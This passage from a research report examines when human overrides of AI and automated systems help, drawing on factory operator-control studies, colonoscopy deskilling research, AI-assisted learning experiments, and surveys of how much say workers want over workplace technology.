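One of the underlying experiments used the same design for different tasks. In identifying fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent, and people with AI support 69 per cent. In classifying images of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while those who are bad at it can't and replace right answers with wrong ones.

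Most of those experiments did not involve generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later automated meta-analysis by the same researchers, covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. By October 2026 it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers).

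The loss looks larger than in 2024, as one would expect if the AI is now more often the stronger partner. But the two estimates have wide, overlapping margins of error, so the difference may be due to chance. The newer figures also probably understate current systems, because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The studies differed in many other ways, so this correlation doesn't prove that dividing the work causes the improvement. But it suggests that the usual arrangement, in which the AI produces a complete answer and a person decides whether to change it, may not be the best use of either.

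Zalando has since moved in this direction. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, describe a newer system for its sales campaigns. For each product, the system picks the discount that maximises:

long-term profit + α × revenue during the sale

People choose α, which sets how much long-term profit the company will give up for revenue now. They see the predicted results of several values before deciding, and can intervene manually in unforeseen circumstances such as a pandemic. In 23 tests across 12 markets in 2023 and 2024, the system produced about 6 per cent more profit than the earlier mix of algorithms, manual analysis and rules of thumb, with no loss of sales or revenue.

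The new system also had daily instead of weekly forecasts, so the tests can't show how much of the gain came from changing what people control, but a company can clearly get better results while reducing people's control over individual outputs and leaving them in charge of the goal. The planner could have a similar role if she decided how much worse it is to run out of rakes than to have too many, and let the system work out how many to order.

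### Which overrides help?

An override is most likely to help when the person knows something relevant that the system does not. The call workers in Allegheny County had such knowledge, and the managers in Peru probably did too. The Swiss participants did not, and their changes made the results worse. General expertise is a weaker sign that an override will help. As systems improve, fewer people will outperform them on average, but the planner who knows that a customer cancelled an order this morning can still correct the system until someone enters the cancellation.

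Extra knowledge isn't enough if people apply it too widely. Zalando's category managers knew their markets, but a discount that made sense in one country went out to every country. If the planner hears that a chain of shops has cancelled an order for 2,000 rakes, she has a good reason to cut the rake forecast by 2,000, but a feeling that business is slow doesn't justify cutting the forecasts for spades and hoses too.

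People also usually need time and access to the original information to recognise the error before it has consequences. The call workers could compare the score with the family's records. If the planner sees only a number and has thirty seconds to approve it, she may catch a forecast of zero or a million, but she will probably miss one that is wrong by a third.

Zalando's experiments suggest that a firm could screen overrides automatically and let only the promising ones through. But the company's ranking relied on its own software's predictions. If the software has no record of the cancelled order, the planner's correction will look like a mistake, and the screen could block the most valuable overrides. Zalando's ranking worked on average, but it may still have been wrong about some of the managers' best ideas. A firm could reduce this risk by asking for the reason behind a blocked override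 and letting it through if the reason is a fact missing from the system's data.

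## What happens when operators are made responsible for automated machines?

Factory operators who are responsible for handling an automated machine's faults can often keep it running more of the time, partly because they learn to prevent faults. This kind of control goes further than overriding a forecast, which corrects one bad output, because operators who handle faults may be able to prevent the next one. Much of the evidence comes from research that psychologists at the University of Sheffield began publishing around 1990.

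### Who fixes the machine?

When factories installed computer-controlled machines, they had to decide who would deal with breakdowns. Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990), in *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, distinguish two designs. Under specialist control, operators only run and watch the machines, and specialists such as engineers handle the problems. Under operator control, operators handle most problems themselves.

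If a machine that fits components onto circuit boards jams, an operator under specialist control calls an engineer and waits. Under operator control, she clears the jam, looks for the cause and restarts the machine, and she calls an engineer only if she can't fix the fault herself.

Specialist control was the more common design. Parker (1994), in *Towards a new approach to job design research within modern manufacturing*, traces it to Frederick Taylor, whose "scientific management" broke factory work into small tasks and left the planning and problem-solving to managers. Workers in such jobs often came to see their own role narrowly too. When an interviewer asked one operator for ideas about improving quality, the operator began, "Well, I've never really thought about it actually."

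Computers strengthened the case for giving operators a broader role. They took over routine decisions and left operators with the problems that nobody had programmed the machine to handle. Mistakes became more expensive, particularly where several machines were linked. But Parker gives several reasons why firms still kept the old design. Retraining people and changing equipment cost money, and supervisors and engineers could lose some authority. Some unions suspected that broader jobs meant harder work. Managers tended to prefer quick, measurable savings and had little clear evidence that redesigning jobs would pay.

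Attitudes had begun to change by the end of the decade. In a chapter of Cooper and Robertson's *International Review of Industrial and Organizational Psychology* (2004), Toby Wall, Stephen Wood and Desmond Leach describe a survey, published in 1999, of 564 British manufacturers. In that survey, 72 per cent of the firms had adopted some form of empowerment, but only 23 per cent used it extensively. Four years later, the share using it extensively had nearly doubled. These figures cover every kind of empowerment, so they don't measure how many firms let operators repair machines.

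### The first test

The 1990 study followed operators of computer-controlled assembly machines as control passed from specialists to the operators. Downtime, the time machines stand idle because of problems, fell after the change, and fell most on "high-variance" systems, where operators face more unpredictable problems.

Operators also reported more satisfaction with the work itself and less work pressure. The extra responsibility may have reduced the pressure because operators who have to meet a production target can find it more stressful to wait beside a stopped machine for an engineer than to fix it themselves. If so, operator control relieved some of the strain of answering for results they could not influence.

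The researchers did not assign operators to the two designs at random, so something else could have changed at the same time. People may also work differently because researchers are paying attention to them. In the Hawthorne studies of the 1920s and 1930s, performance rose when investigators improved working conditions and also when they later made them worse. But attention alone doesn't easily explain the 1990 result, because it should have helped on all the machines. The gain was larger on the high-variance systems, as one would expect if handling faults mattered most.

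The improvement in satisfaction is harder to trace to one cause. Wall, Corbett and colleagues, in *Advanced manufacturing technology and work design*, identify four aspects of an operator's job that automation can change: her level of control, the amount of thinking the work demands, her responsibility for production, and her contact with other people. Making her responsible for fixing faults probably changes all four. She may enjoy having more control, or she may simply find solving problems more interesting than watching a machine.

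### Shorter stoppages or fewer of them?

Operator control might reduce downtime simply because nobody has to wait for an engineer. It might also teach operators how to prevent faults. Records of individual stoppages can help to tell these explanations apart, because:

total downtime = number of stoppages × average length of a stoppage

The invented figures below show how each could produce nearly the same improvement.

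| | Stoppages per shift | Average length | Total downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist control | 10 | 12 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Operators respond faster | 10 | 7 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Operators prevent faults | 6 | 12 minutes | 72 minutes |

In 1991, Paul Jackson and Toby Wall tested whether the benefit came from less waiting or from greater skill, using data from an earlier redesign in which operators had learned basic maintenance and how to correct faults. Less waiting would have made stoppages shorter but no less frequent, while greater skill would have reduced their number. The data clearly supported the skill explanation. Parker cites the result as evidence that operators learn to anticipate and prevent faults, possibly because they come to understand their causes better.

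A drop in recorded stoppages is good evidence of prevention only if stoppages were counted the same way throughout. If a log included only the faults that an engineer was called to fix, it would show fewer stoppages once operators began clearing jams themselves, even if the machine jammed as often as before.

Wall, Jackson and Davids (1992), in *Operator work design and robotics system performance*, studied a robotics line where a new payment system had led operators to take on more of the fault management. They had data from 101 shifts before the change and 127 shifts after it. The line's uptime gradually increased. At first, this was because operators responded faster, which shortened stoppages. Later, uptime rose further because they were also preventing faults.

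The order of these gains is the best evidence that the operators were learning. An operator can stop waiting for engineers as soon as she is allowed to clear jams herself, but she needs time to learn what causes them. The researchers had also predicted this order. A line improving for an unrelated reason would not necessarily have followed it.

The new pay system makes the result harder to interpret because it may have given operators a reason to try harder as well as to take over the faults. Parker notes that most researchers at the time thought better-designed jobs improved performance by motivating people. But an operator can't work out why a robot keeps dropping a part just by trying harder. Perhaps the pay system motivated operators to learn, and they could do so because they dealt with the faults themselves. A study of one line can't separate the effect of the pay system from the effect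 of dealing with the faults.

A firm could cut the wait for an engineer by stationing one beside the line, but if the operators' jobs stayed the same, this might still keep them from learning. The operator sees what happened just before the machine stopped, such as a new batch of components or an odd noise, while the engineer finds out which repair worked. Unless they share this information, neither can easily connect the cause of the problem with the repair that fixed it. Parker cites an argument from the 1980s that operator control maintains this "learning link" because the people who detect problems also deal with them.

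Operators who control their machines still need specialists to handle the difficult faults. Jackson and Wall suggested that specialists should also train and advise the operators.

### When responsibility was not enough

Leach, Jackson and Wall (2001), in *Realizing the potential of empowerment*, studied a scheme that had given operators of complex technology more responsibility for managing faults but had not improved performance as expected. Their investigations pointed to a lack of suitable feedback, so they arranged for operators to receive specific, timely information about the faults they could correct themselves.

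After that, the operators called out engineers less often and the machines were in productive use more of the time. Call-outs kept falling as the feedback continued, as one would expect if the operators were still learning. Operators also reported that knowledge was spreading more widely and that expensive mistakes had become less likely. Their motivation did not change, and the scheme showed no sign of harming their well-being.

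The operators improved without reporting that they were more motivated, which is stronger evidence of learning than a rise in performance alone. This also shows why a scheme that seems generous can disappoint a firm. An operator may clear the same fault every day without realising that she could prevent it, particularly if colleagues on other shifts are clearing it too and nobody counts the total.

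But the operators were already responsible for the machines when the feedback began, so the study shows only what feedback added to responsibility, not whether feedback would have been useless without it. Operators under specialist control might also have prevented some faults if somebody had told them which of their actions caused those faults.

People's confidence in their ability may matter as well as their knowledge. The chapter by Wall, Wood and Leach describes a study of 337 service employees that compared the four parts of psychological empowerment (meaning, competence, self-determination and impact) with supervisors' ratings of performance. Only competence was related to performance once the researchers controlled for the other parts. That fits the learning explanation, but the study measured people's belief in their ability rather than what they knew. It also measured everything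 at about the same time, so good performance may have made people feel competent.

### A broader view of the job

Responsibility may also change what people think their job is. For her doctoral thesis, which Wall supervised, Parker ran field studies measuring whether shop-floor employees saw wider production problems as their own concern and what they thought good performance required.

One company introduced *kaizen*, a programme of continuous improvement, without giving employees more control over their jobs, and the employees' view of their role did not change. In another setting, employees received more autonomy along with new production methods and developed a broader view of their work. Employees with this broader view also scored better on supervisors' ratings and measures of skill.

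The link with supervisors' ratings could partly reflect favouritism, since a supervisor may give high marks to people who share management's concerns. The contrast between the companies is also only suggestive, as they differed in many other ways. Still, the kaizen result suggests that employees may not take ownership of a system if their firm won't let them change how it runs. The planner at the garden-tool company may treat a faulty forecast as the software team's problem if the company has always told her that it is.

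### Does operator control always pay?

A factory can manage without operator control if little goes wrong or if every fault has a standard remedy. Parker explains this by how uncertain the work is. Managers can write rules for predictable work and check that people follow them. When work is unpredictable, they can't write a rule for every fault, and a supervisor can't make every decision quickly or well, so it makes more sense to leave decisions to the person at the machine. Tight rules and traditional supervision may be enough where a factory makes few versions of a product on reliable machines for a stable market.

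Wall, Cordery and Clegg (2002) generalize this in *Empowerment, Performance, and Operational Uncertainty*. Drawing on five fields, including work design and human factors, they argue that empowerment's effect on performance depends on how uncertain the work is, so it should not be treated as a remedy for every workplace. Their paper is theoretical and presents no new test, but the 1990 study fits the argument well, since operator control helped most on the high-variance systems.

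A firm can also reduce the uncertainty. Parker cites a factory that cut a punch press's setup time from at least three hours to under nine minutes. A simpler procedure can let operators do a job that previously needed a specialist, so making a machine easier to understand can be a step towards operator control, even if it might seem to make skilled operators less important.

Company-level evidence suggests that empowerment can matter more than the production system around it. *Integrated manufacturing, empowerment, and company performance* (Patterson, West and Wall, 2004) studied 80 manufacturers. It measured how far each used "integrated manufacturing", a combination of advanced technology, just-in-time inventory control (making or receiving parts only when needed) and total quality management. It also measured empowerment, defined as richer jobs and more development of employees' skills.

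Companies that empowered their employees more performed better later, even after the researchers controlled for earlier performance. Higher productivity seemed to raise their profits. Integrated manufacturing had little relationship with later performance, although advanced technology was a minor exception. Companies that used more integrated manufacturing also tended to empower their employees more, so the new systems did not generally go with narrower jobs.

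Accounting for past performance helps to rule out the possibility that successful companies could simply afford more training. Good management could still explain both the empowerment and the performance, since a capable team might improve jobs, choose better products and negotiate better prices in the same year. The study also measured empowerment much more broadly than the power to repair a machine, so it supports operator control only indirectly.

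From interviews and observations in six American plants, Vidal concludes in *Manufacturing Empowerment* that lean production can bring considerable gains in performance without substantive empowerment of workers. Many managers were content with a system that was good enough, even if it lacked some of the practices that advocates of lean production consider essential. This is compatible with the study of 80 companies, since empowerment may improve results on average without being necessary, and Vidal's plants might have done even better with more of it. His findings help explain why a manager whose factory is already improving may see no need to reorganise everybody's job.

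### How much of this applies to AI?

The factory studies show that people can learn to run an automated system better when they have to deal with its failures. They are less useful for estimating how much a company would gain by giving employees similar responsibility for AI. The Sheffield field studies involved small numbers of operators and did not randomly assign them to different kinds of control. The companies that agreed to let researchers in may also have been better prepared for change than most.

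Random assignment is easier in a laboratory. *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies* (2025) reports a simulation in which 40 students assembled customised keyboards, first by hand and then with a collaborative robot, a robot arm designed to work safely beside people. The robot could fetch keyboards, scan their barcodes, lay out the keys in order and check the finished product. Each student had to make five 40-key keyboards, with seven and a half minutes for each.

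The students drew cards to determine how much control they had over the robot. All of them could pause it. Two of the three groups could also change its speed and decide which tasks it did, and one of these groups could edit the robot's programs as well. Most students with control over speed and tasks used it. Working with the robot often made them more productive and their work more motivating, but production was frequently unreliable and there were more psychological safety risks. The study also measured whether people knew what state the system was in and whether they relied on it too much.

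Productivity may have risen partly because of practice, since everyone had already assembled the same keyboards by hand. The students also had at most 45 minutes with the robot. On the robotics line in the 1992 study, the gains from prevention came only after operators had been handling faults for some time, so such a short session might show beginners' mistakes but not what they would eventually learn. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people given the controls will use them well from the first day.

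A bigger difficulty is that an AI system can produce a bad answer and keep running, whereas everyone nearby can see when a machine has stopped. The planner may not notice if a change in the data makes every forecast 6 per cent too high. When she does find a bad forecast, the system may not be faulty, since even a good model will sometimes be wrong about what customers buy. An operator who treated every wrong forecast as a fault would keep adjusting a system that was working properly.

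The cause of a failure can be hard to find even when the failure is obvious. *Investigating Downtime and Trouble-Shooting in Computer-Controlled Production Systems* found support in failure records for the view that computer-controlled systems were hard to maintain because people struggled to trace faults through the controllers. Factory operators couldn't always see what had broken, but they could often inspect the parts, try a repair and see whether the machine ran. Someone using a large AI model that another company maintains usually can't inspect or repair the model, and the supplier may change it before she has learned how it behaves.

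The closest equivalent of operator control may therefore be the parts of an AI system that employees can see and change. With the right access and training, the planner could fix a broken data feed, remove a duplicate product code, or add a missing promotion to the sales calendar without waiting for a specialist. She might also learn to check the calendar before the forecast runs, so that the error doesn't recur. By contrast, the child-protection workers in Allegheny County could override wrong risk scores one family at a time, but this did not fix the faulty data behind them.

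The planner would also need better feedback than a monthly accuracy figure. The operators in the 2001 study improved when they received prompt information about specific faults they could correct. She could get a weekly list that separates forecasts that failed because of wrong or missing data from those that failed because customers behaved unexpectedly. She could fix the data problems, and learn from the other failures when to leave the model alone or ask a specialist whether it needs retraining.

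The company could test this without giving her control of the whole system. It could choose some product groups at random, let planners handle the data faults in those groups, and leave faults in the other groups to the software team. If it recorded how many faults occurred and how long each lasted, it could see whether planners were only responding faster or also preventing faults. The test would need to run long enough to detect prevention, which came later than faster responses on the robotics line.

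## Does keeping people in control keep them skilled?

Control over an automated system keeps people skilled only if it also makes them practise. A planner who may overrule every forecast can still forget how to make one if she only approves them. The factory operators who learned to prevent faults were allowed to deal with them and did so as part of their daily work.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem for industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who consider human operators unreliable automate as much as possible and leave operators the tasks that are too hard to automate. Operators then typically have to watch the system and take over when it fails.

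Watching an automated process does not maintain the skills needed to take it over. An experienced operator changing the output by hand makes few adjustments and brings the process smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner. She may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from her own clumsy correction. She needs more skill than usual because she takes over when something has already gone wrong.

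Knowledge also depends on practice. People recall quickly what they use often, and Bainbridge argues that knowledge of how a process behaves develops only when people use it and see the results. An operator taking over also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, which someone who has to step in suddenly cannot do.

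Watching is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a firm installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she has no good way to judge which of its decisions to accept.

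A firm may not notice the loss of skill for years. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, and Bainbridge warned that such plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have.

Bainbridge cites studies for several of these steps, but the paper doesn't test its argument as a whole. Later research on pilots supports part of it. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Casner and colleagues found in 2014 that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. This is a concern for office workers, whose work with AI depends mostly on the kinds of skills that weakened.

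### The right to overrule is not practice

Planners can have the authority to change a system's forecasts without getting much practice at forecasting. Suppose two planners at the garden-tool company are both allowed to change any forecast. Each month, one works out her own figure for each of the hundred products before she looks at the system's. The other scans the system's list for anything odd, changes two figures and approves the rest. After a year, the first has made 1,200 forecasts and the second 24.

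The second planner has done nothing obviously wrong. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes how each decision to leave a task to AI can be reasonable and efficient while the decisions together weaken the skill. Her employer also can't assume that she will correct the errors she is able to spot. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed that an AI system had given it.

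*Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters who use generative AI, found signs that some were losing core skills in evaluating applicants. One participant said, "I cannot do my job without ChatGPT." The study also counts choosing what to hand over to AI as a professional skill that can erode. But another recruiter was learning from the AI, because it explained why a complicated formula didn't work. Interviews can't show how common either experience is. A junior recruiter who can't work without ChatGPT may also never have learned the skills, rather than lost them.

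### Did AI make experienced doctors worse?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen, but the doctor still steers the camera and interprets what it shows. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors, with an average of 27.6 years of experience, at four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021.

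The clinics were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

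If AI caused the fall, lack of practice probably doesn't explain it. Doctors still did almost half of colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and those with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to find adenomas in three months. Budzyń's team suggests that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. The team cites an experiment in which doctors detected less on mammograms when they expected help from AI. If the team is right, the problem is a lapse of attention, which a doctor might reverse much faster than a loss of skill.

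AI may also not have caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. The clinics with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if their early results had been partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed.

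A newer study found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

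| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors find more polyps while they had it. Afterwards, they found about as many by themselves as they had at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results barely changed in any phase.

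The two studies may both be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. But their experienced doctors got no benefit from the AI and may never have relied on it much, in which case their skills had little reason to decline. The margin of error also allows for a fall of about five percentage points among them. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, and all of them had more experience by then, which could have hidden a loss.

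Evidence from other workplaces is less formal. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a study of an AI system for planning radiation treatment for cancer, several staff said they had become slower at planning without it. In a workshop, the researchers asked two of them to make a plan from scratch and saw the result as a vivid example of deskilling. A test of two people is weak evidence, and slower planning doesn't necessarily mean worse plans.

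### Learning a new skill with AI

People who are still learning may have more to lose than experts. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. All of them used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and then took a quiz without AI.

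Participants who had the AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. The difference is fairly large (d = 0.74, p = 0.01). The AI group was not significantly faster, although the assistant could write complete, correct solutions to both tasks. Some people spent several minutes composing a single question for the assistant.

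The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. A typical participant without AI ran into three errors while working, compared with one in the AI group. The group without AI had to understand each error to get past it, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why that group learned more. The factory operators learned in much the same way.

Everyone in the AI group had full control, since they could accept, change or ignore whatever the assistant wrote. What they learned varied with how they used it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six patterns:

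| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
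| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people in the last three rows did about as well as those without AI, or better. But they chose how to work, and curious or capable programmers may both ask more questions and score higher on quizzes. The top score comes from two people, too few to base a training programme on. Typing effort apparently made no difference, because people who retyped the AI's code learned no more than people who pasted it.

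The experiment measured what people knew right after a task of about half an hour. A programmer at work would have months to learn the library and more reason to do so. Participants were also told to finish as fast as they could, which encourages handing the work to the assistant. On the other hand, the assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older model. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, which do more of the work and leave people with fewer questions to ask.

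### Does an early say help people learn?

Letting people overrule an AI can still give them practice if it gives them a reason to think each case through. Frank Ma, Stijn Masschelein and Vincent Chong tested this in *Incentive Contracts and the Timing to Introduce Flexibility on Employee Learning*. They gave 161 people online tasks that simulated working with AI on decisions such as mortgage applications. Some could overrule the AI from the start, and others only later. According to the University of Auckland's *Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* (2024), those who could overrule it from the start were more motivated and learned more about the task. The effect was stronger when their pay depended on their results.

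Ma's explanation is that having the final say early on gives people more chances to overrule the system, and that incentive pay makes them try harder to get the decision right. If so, the benefit comes from practice, and authority helps by making the practice worthwhile. A planner who has the final say but gains nothing from a better forecast may not bother to work out her own.

People who got the final say early also had it for longer, so the benefit may have come from more practice rather than from the timing. The university's account gives no figures for the size of the effect. The experiment studied beginners learning a task, so it can't show whether having the final say would keep experts skilled over several years.

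Even so, the result complicates the case for making people use a system at first. Doing so raised later uptake among the Chinese education company's salespeople, but they already knew how to choose a teacher by hand. A new planner who spends her first months with forecasts she cannot change might come to appreciate the system without learning to forecast herself.

### How to keep people in practice

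The obvious remedy is to schedule some work without the system. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if they can't. One of the cancer doctors in the radiation study makes at least one treatment plan a week without AI and compares this to "sharpening the blade". The practice is sensible, but we can't tell from one doctor's habit whether it keeps people skilled.

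The doctors in the Polish study worked without AI on many days, far more manual practice than most firms would schedule, and still found fewer adenomas. If AI caused the decline, manual practice may not preserve skill when people have stopped giving the work their full attention. Feedback on their unaided results might help, because a doctor who sees her own detection rate falling has a reason to look harder.

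Manual practice also fails if people quietly use the AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it. In the next pilot, about 25 per cent still did, despite stricter instructions. A firm that wants a day without AI may have to switch the system off.

If pilots keep their hand-flying skills fairly well but not their diagnostic skills, as the research suggests, an hour of diagnosing unfamiliar failures is probably worth more than an hour of routine manual flying. Simulators can provide this practice, but they cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of a fixed response to each fault. Training also can't prepare people for a system they don't know exists. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) gives the example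 of the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which software that the pilots had not been told about forced the aircraft into a dive.

Another remedy is to have people form their own judgement before they see the AI's. Each month, the planner could forecast sales of ten products before seeing the system's forecasts, and later check hers against actual sales. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept an AI's answer, can reduce over-reliance. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback prompting people to reflect on their own thinking led them to hand less of it to AI assistants. Both findings are about how people use AI in the moment and don't show that their skills last longer.

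Doing the work twice also takes time. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a system performed worse with computer assistance, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Doing this for ten products a month may be a better compromise than doing it for a hundred.

Under rotation, employees take turns working without the system. This keeps several people in practice, but each gets less practice. If four planners took turns monthly, each would forecast by hand three times a year. The colonoscopy studies resemble two kinds of rotation. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, and their unaided work seemed to suffer, while the Norwegian doctors worked for months at a time with AI and then without it, and showed no clear loss. Longer stretches without AI may give people time to stop expecting help. But the studies differed in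 country, AI system and measure, and neither compared schedules, so this idea still needs testing.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

People have long let skills go when machines took over the work. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accountants, who used to do raw calculations and now use software for them while they look for better tax strategies. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact syntax of commands will likewise matter less in programming, and they left it out of their quiz. They think reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts still matter because people need these skills to check what an AI has written, but their participants failed to acquire them.

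Whether to maintain a skill for emergencies depends on how often people will need it and how much difference practice makes. It is worth the cost if:

chance of needing the skill in a given month × loss that practice would prevent > monthly cost of practice

Suppose the forecasting system fails for one month in 40, and a planner who is out of practice would then cost the company £20,000 more in bad forecasts than one who has kept practising. Practice is therefore worth £500 a month, which would easily pay for half a day of her time. If the system failed for only one month in 400, practice would be worth £50 a month, and the company might reasonably let her skill decline.

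But the less often a system fails, the more skill people lose and the more each failure costs. Bainbridge calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. If a month without the system would now cost an extra £200,000 because nobody remembers how to forecast, practice is worth £500 a month again.

How much time people have to recover the skill also matters. The planner could probably relearn her old spreadsheet in a few days, using last month's figures in the meantime. A doctor in the middle of a colonoscopy has no time to relearn a skill. Some failures, such as those in a nuclear reactor, can unfold within seconds. Bainbridge argues that these need a reliable automatic response, so there is little point in training a person to react to them by hand.

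The formula covers emergencies but not everyday checking. If the planner can only notice a wrong figure because she knows how to forecast, she uses that skill every month, however reliable the system is. To test whether the skill helps with checking, a company can add a few known errors to a practice list and see whether planners who still forecast by hand catch more of them than those who don't.

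The company and its employees may also disagree about which skills are worth keeping. Bainbridge notes that skill is a large part of a worker's status, inside and outside the workplace, and describes an automated plant where operators switched the process to manual at night when no managers were present. A planner at the garden-tool company might need to forecast by hand in her next job, even if the company never needs her to.

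## How much say over AI do workers want, and does having it help?

Most employees in the United States want more say over new technology at work than they have. Those with more say are also more satisfied with their jobs, but it is much less certain that having more say causes the satisfaction. Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied* reports both findings, which are among the first results of the American Job Quality Study, a nationally representative survey of more than 18,000 working adults.

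The survey asked about worker voice, not about the power to change a particular output. Only 12 per cent of employees said they had a lot of influence, and 25 per cent some. Many more thought that they and their coworkers should have influence, with 29 per cent wanting a lot and 42 per cent wanting some.

Gallup also compared each person's two answers and found that 55 per cent had less influence over technology than they thought they should have. This "voice gap" was more common for pay (69 per cent) and a little less common for working conditions (48 per cent). The gap for technology hardly varied with age, affecting between 52 and 56 per cent of every major age group between 18 and 64.

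"Some" influence was the most popular answer, so most people are not asking to run the process. The question also covered every kind of new technology, so the planner at the garden-tool company might have answered it with a clumsy expenses app in mind rather than AI.

### Does a say make people more satisfied?

Among employees with a lot of influence over technology, 58 per cent were highly satisfied with their jobs, compared with 24 per cent of those with none. Satisfaction was also higher among people who had as much influence as they thought they should have (46 per cent) than among people with a voice gap (28 per cent).

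These are simple comparisons between groups, and workers with more influence tend to have other advantages too. Senior people help choose the software, but they also have better pay and more interesting work. A firm that asks its staff about a new system probably treats them well in other respects. Someone who likes her job may also rate her influence more generously in a survey.

In a survey of 2,257 employees in a single organisation, those of higher rank reported more autonomy, or discretion over how and when to do their work. Analysts averaged 3.67 on a five-point scale and directors 4.16 (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026, *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*).

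Reich's team found that employees with more autonomy were more likely to use AI. Each extra unit of autonomy was associated with 22 per cent higher odds of use (an odds ratio of 1.22). Having a job that calls for a wider range of skills was more strongly linked to use (1.37). Among people who already used AI, the range of skills also predicted how often they used it and how long they had been using it, but autonomy predicted neither. Perhaps autonomy lets people try a tool, and varied work gives them reasons to keep using it. Neither matters much, because all eight factors in the analysis together explained only 3 per cent of the variation in how often people used AI.

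The same survey measured whether employees felt threatened by AI. Those who felt they had lost control over their work were slightly more likely to use AI, though the result was borderline (p = 0.044). If people avoid systems that take away their control, these employees should have been less likely to use it. Reich and colleagues suggest that some employees adopt AI because their organisation expects it, and then limit how far they let it into their work. It is equally possible that using AI every day made them notice the loss of control. Everyone answered only once, so the data can't show whether the AI use or the feeling of lost control came first.

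The evidence that control over a tool changes attitudes is stronger than the evidence that worker voice does. In an experiment with HR professionals, Blaurock and colleagues decided which systems had control features, so rank and pay can't explain the results. No one has run a similar experiment on worker voice by randomly giving thousands of employees a vote on their company's software.

### Which tasks do people want to keep?

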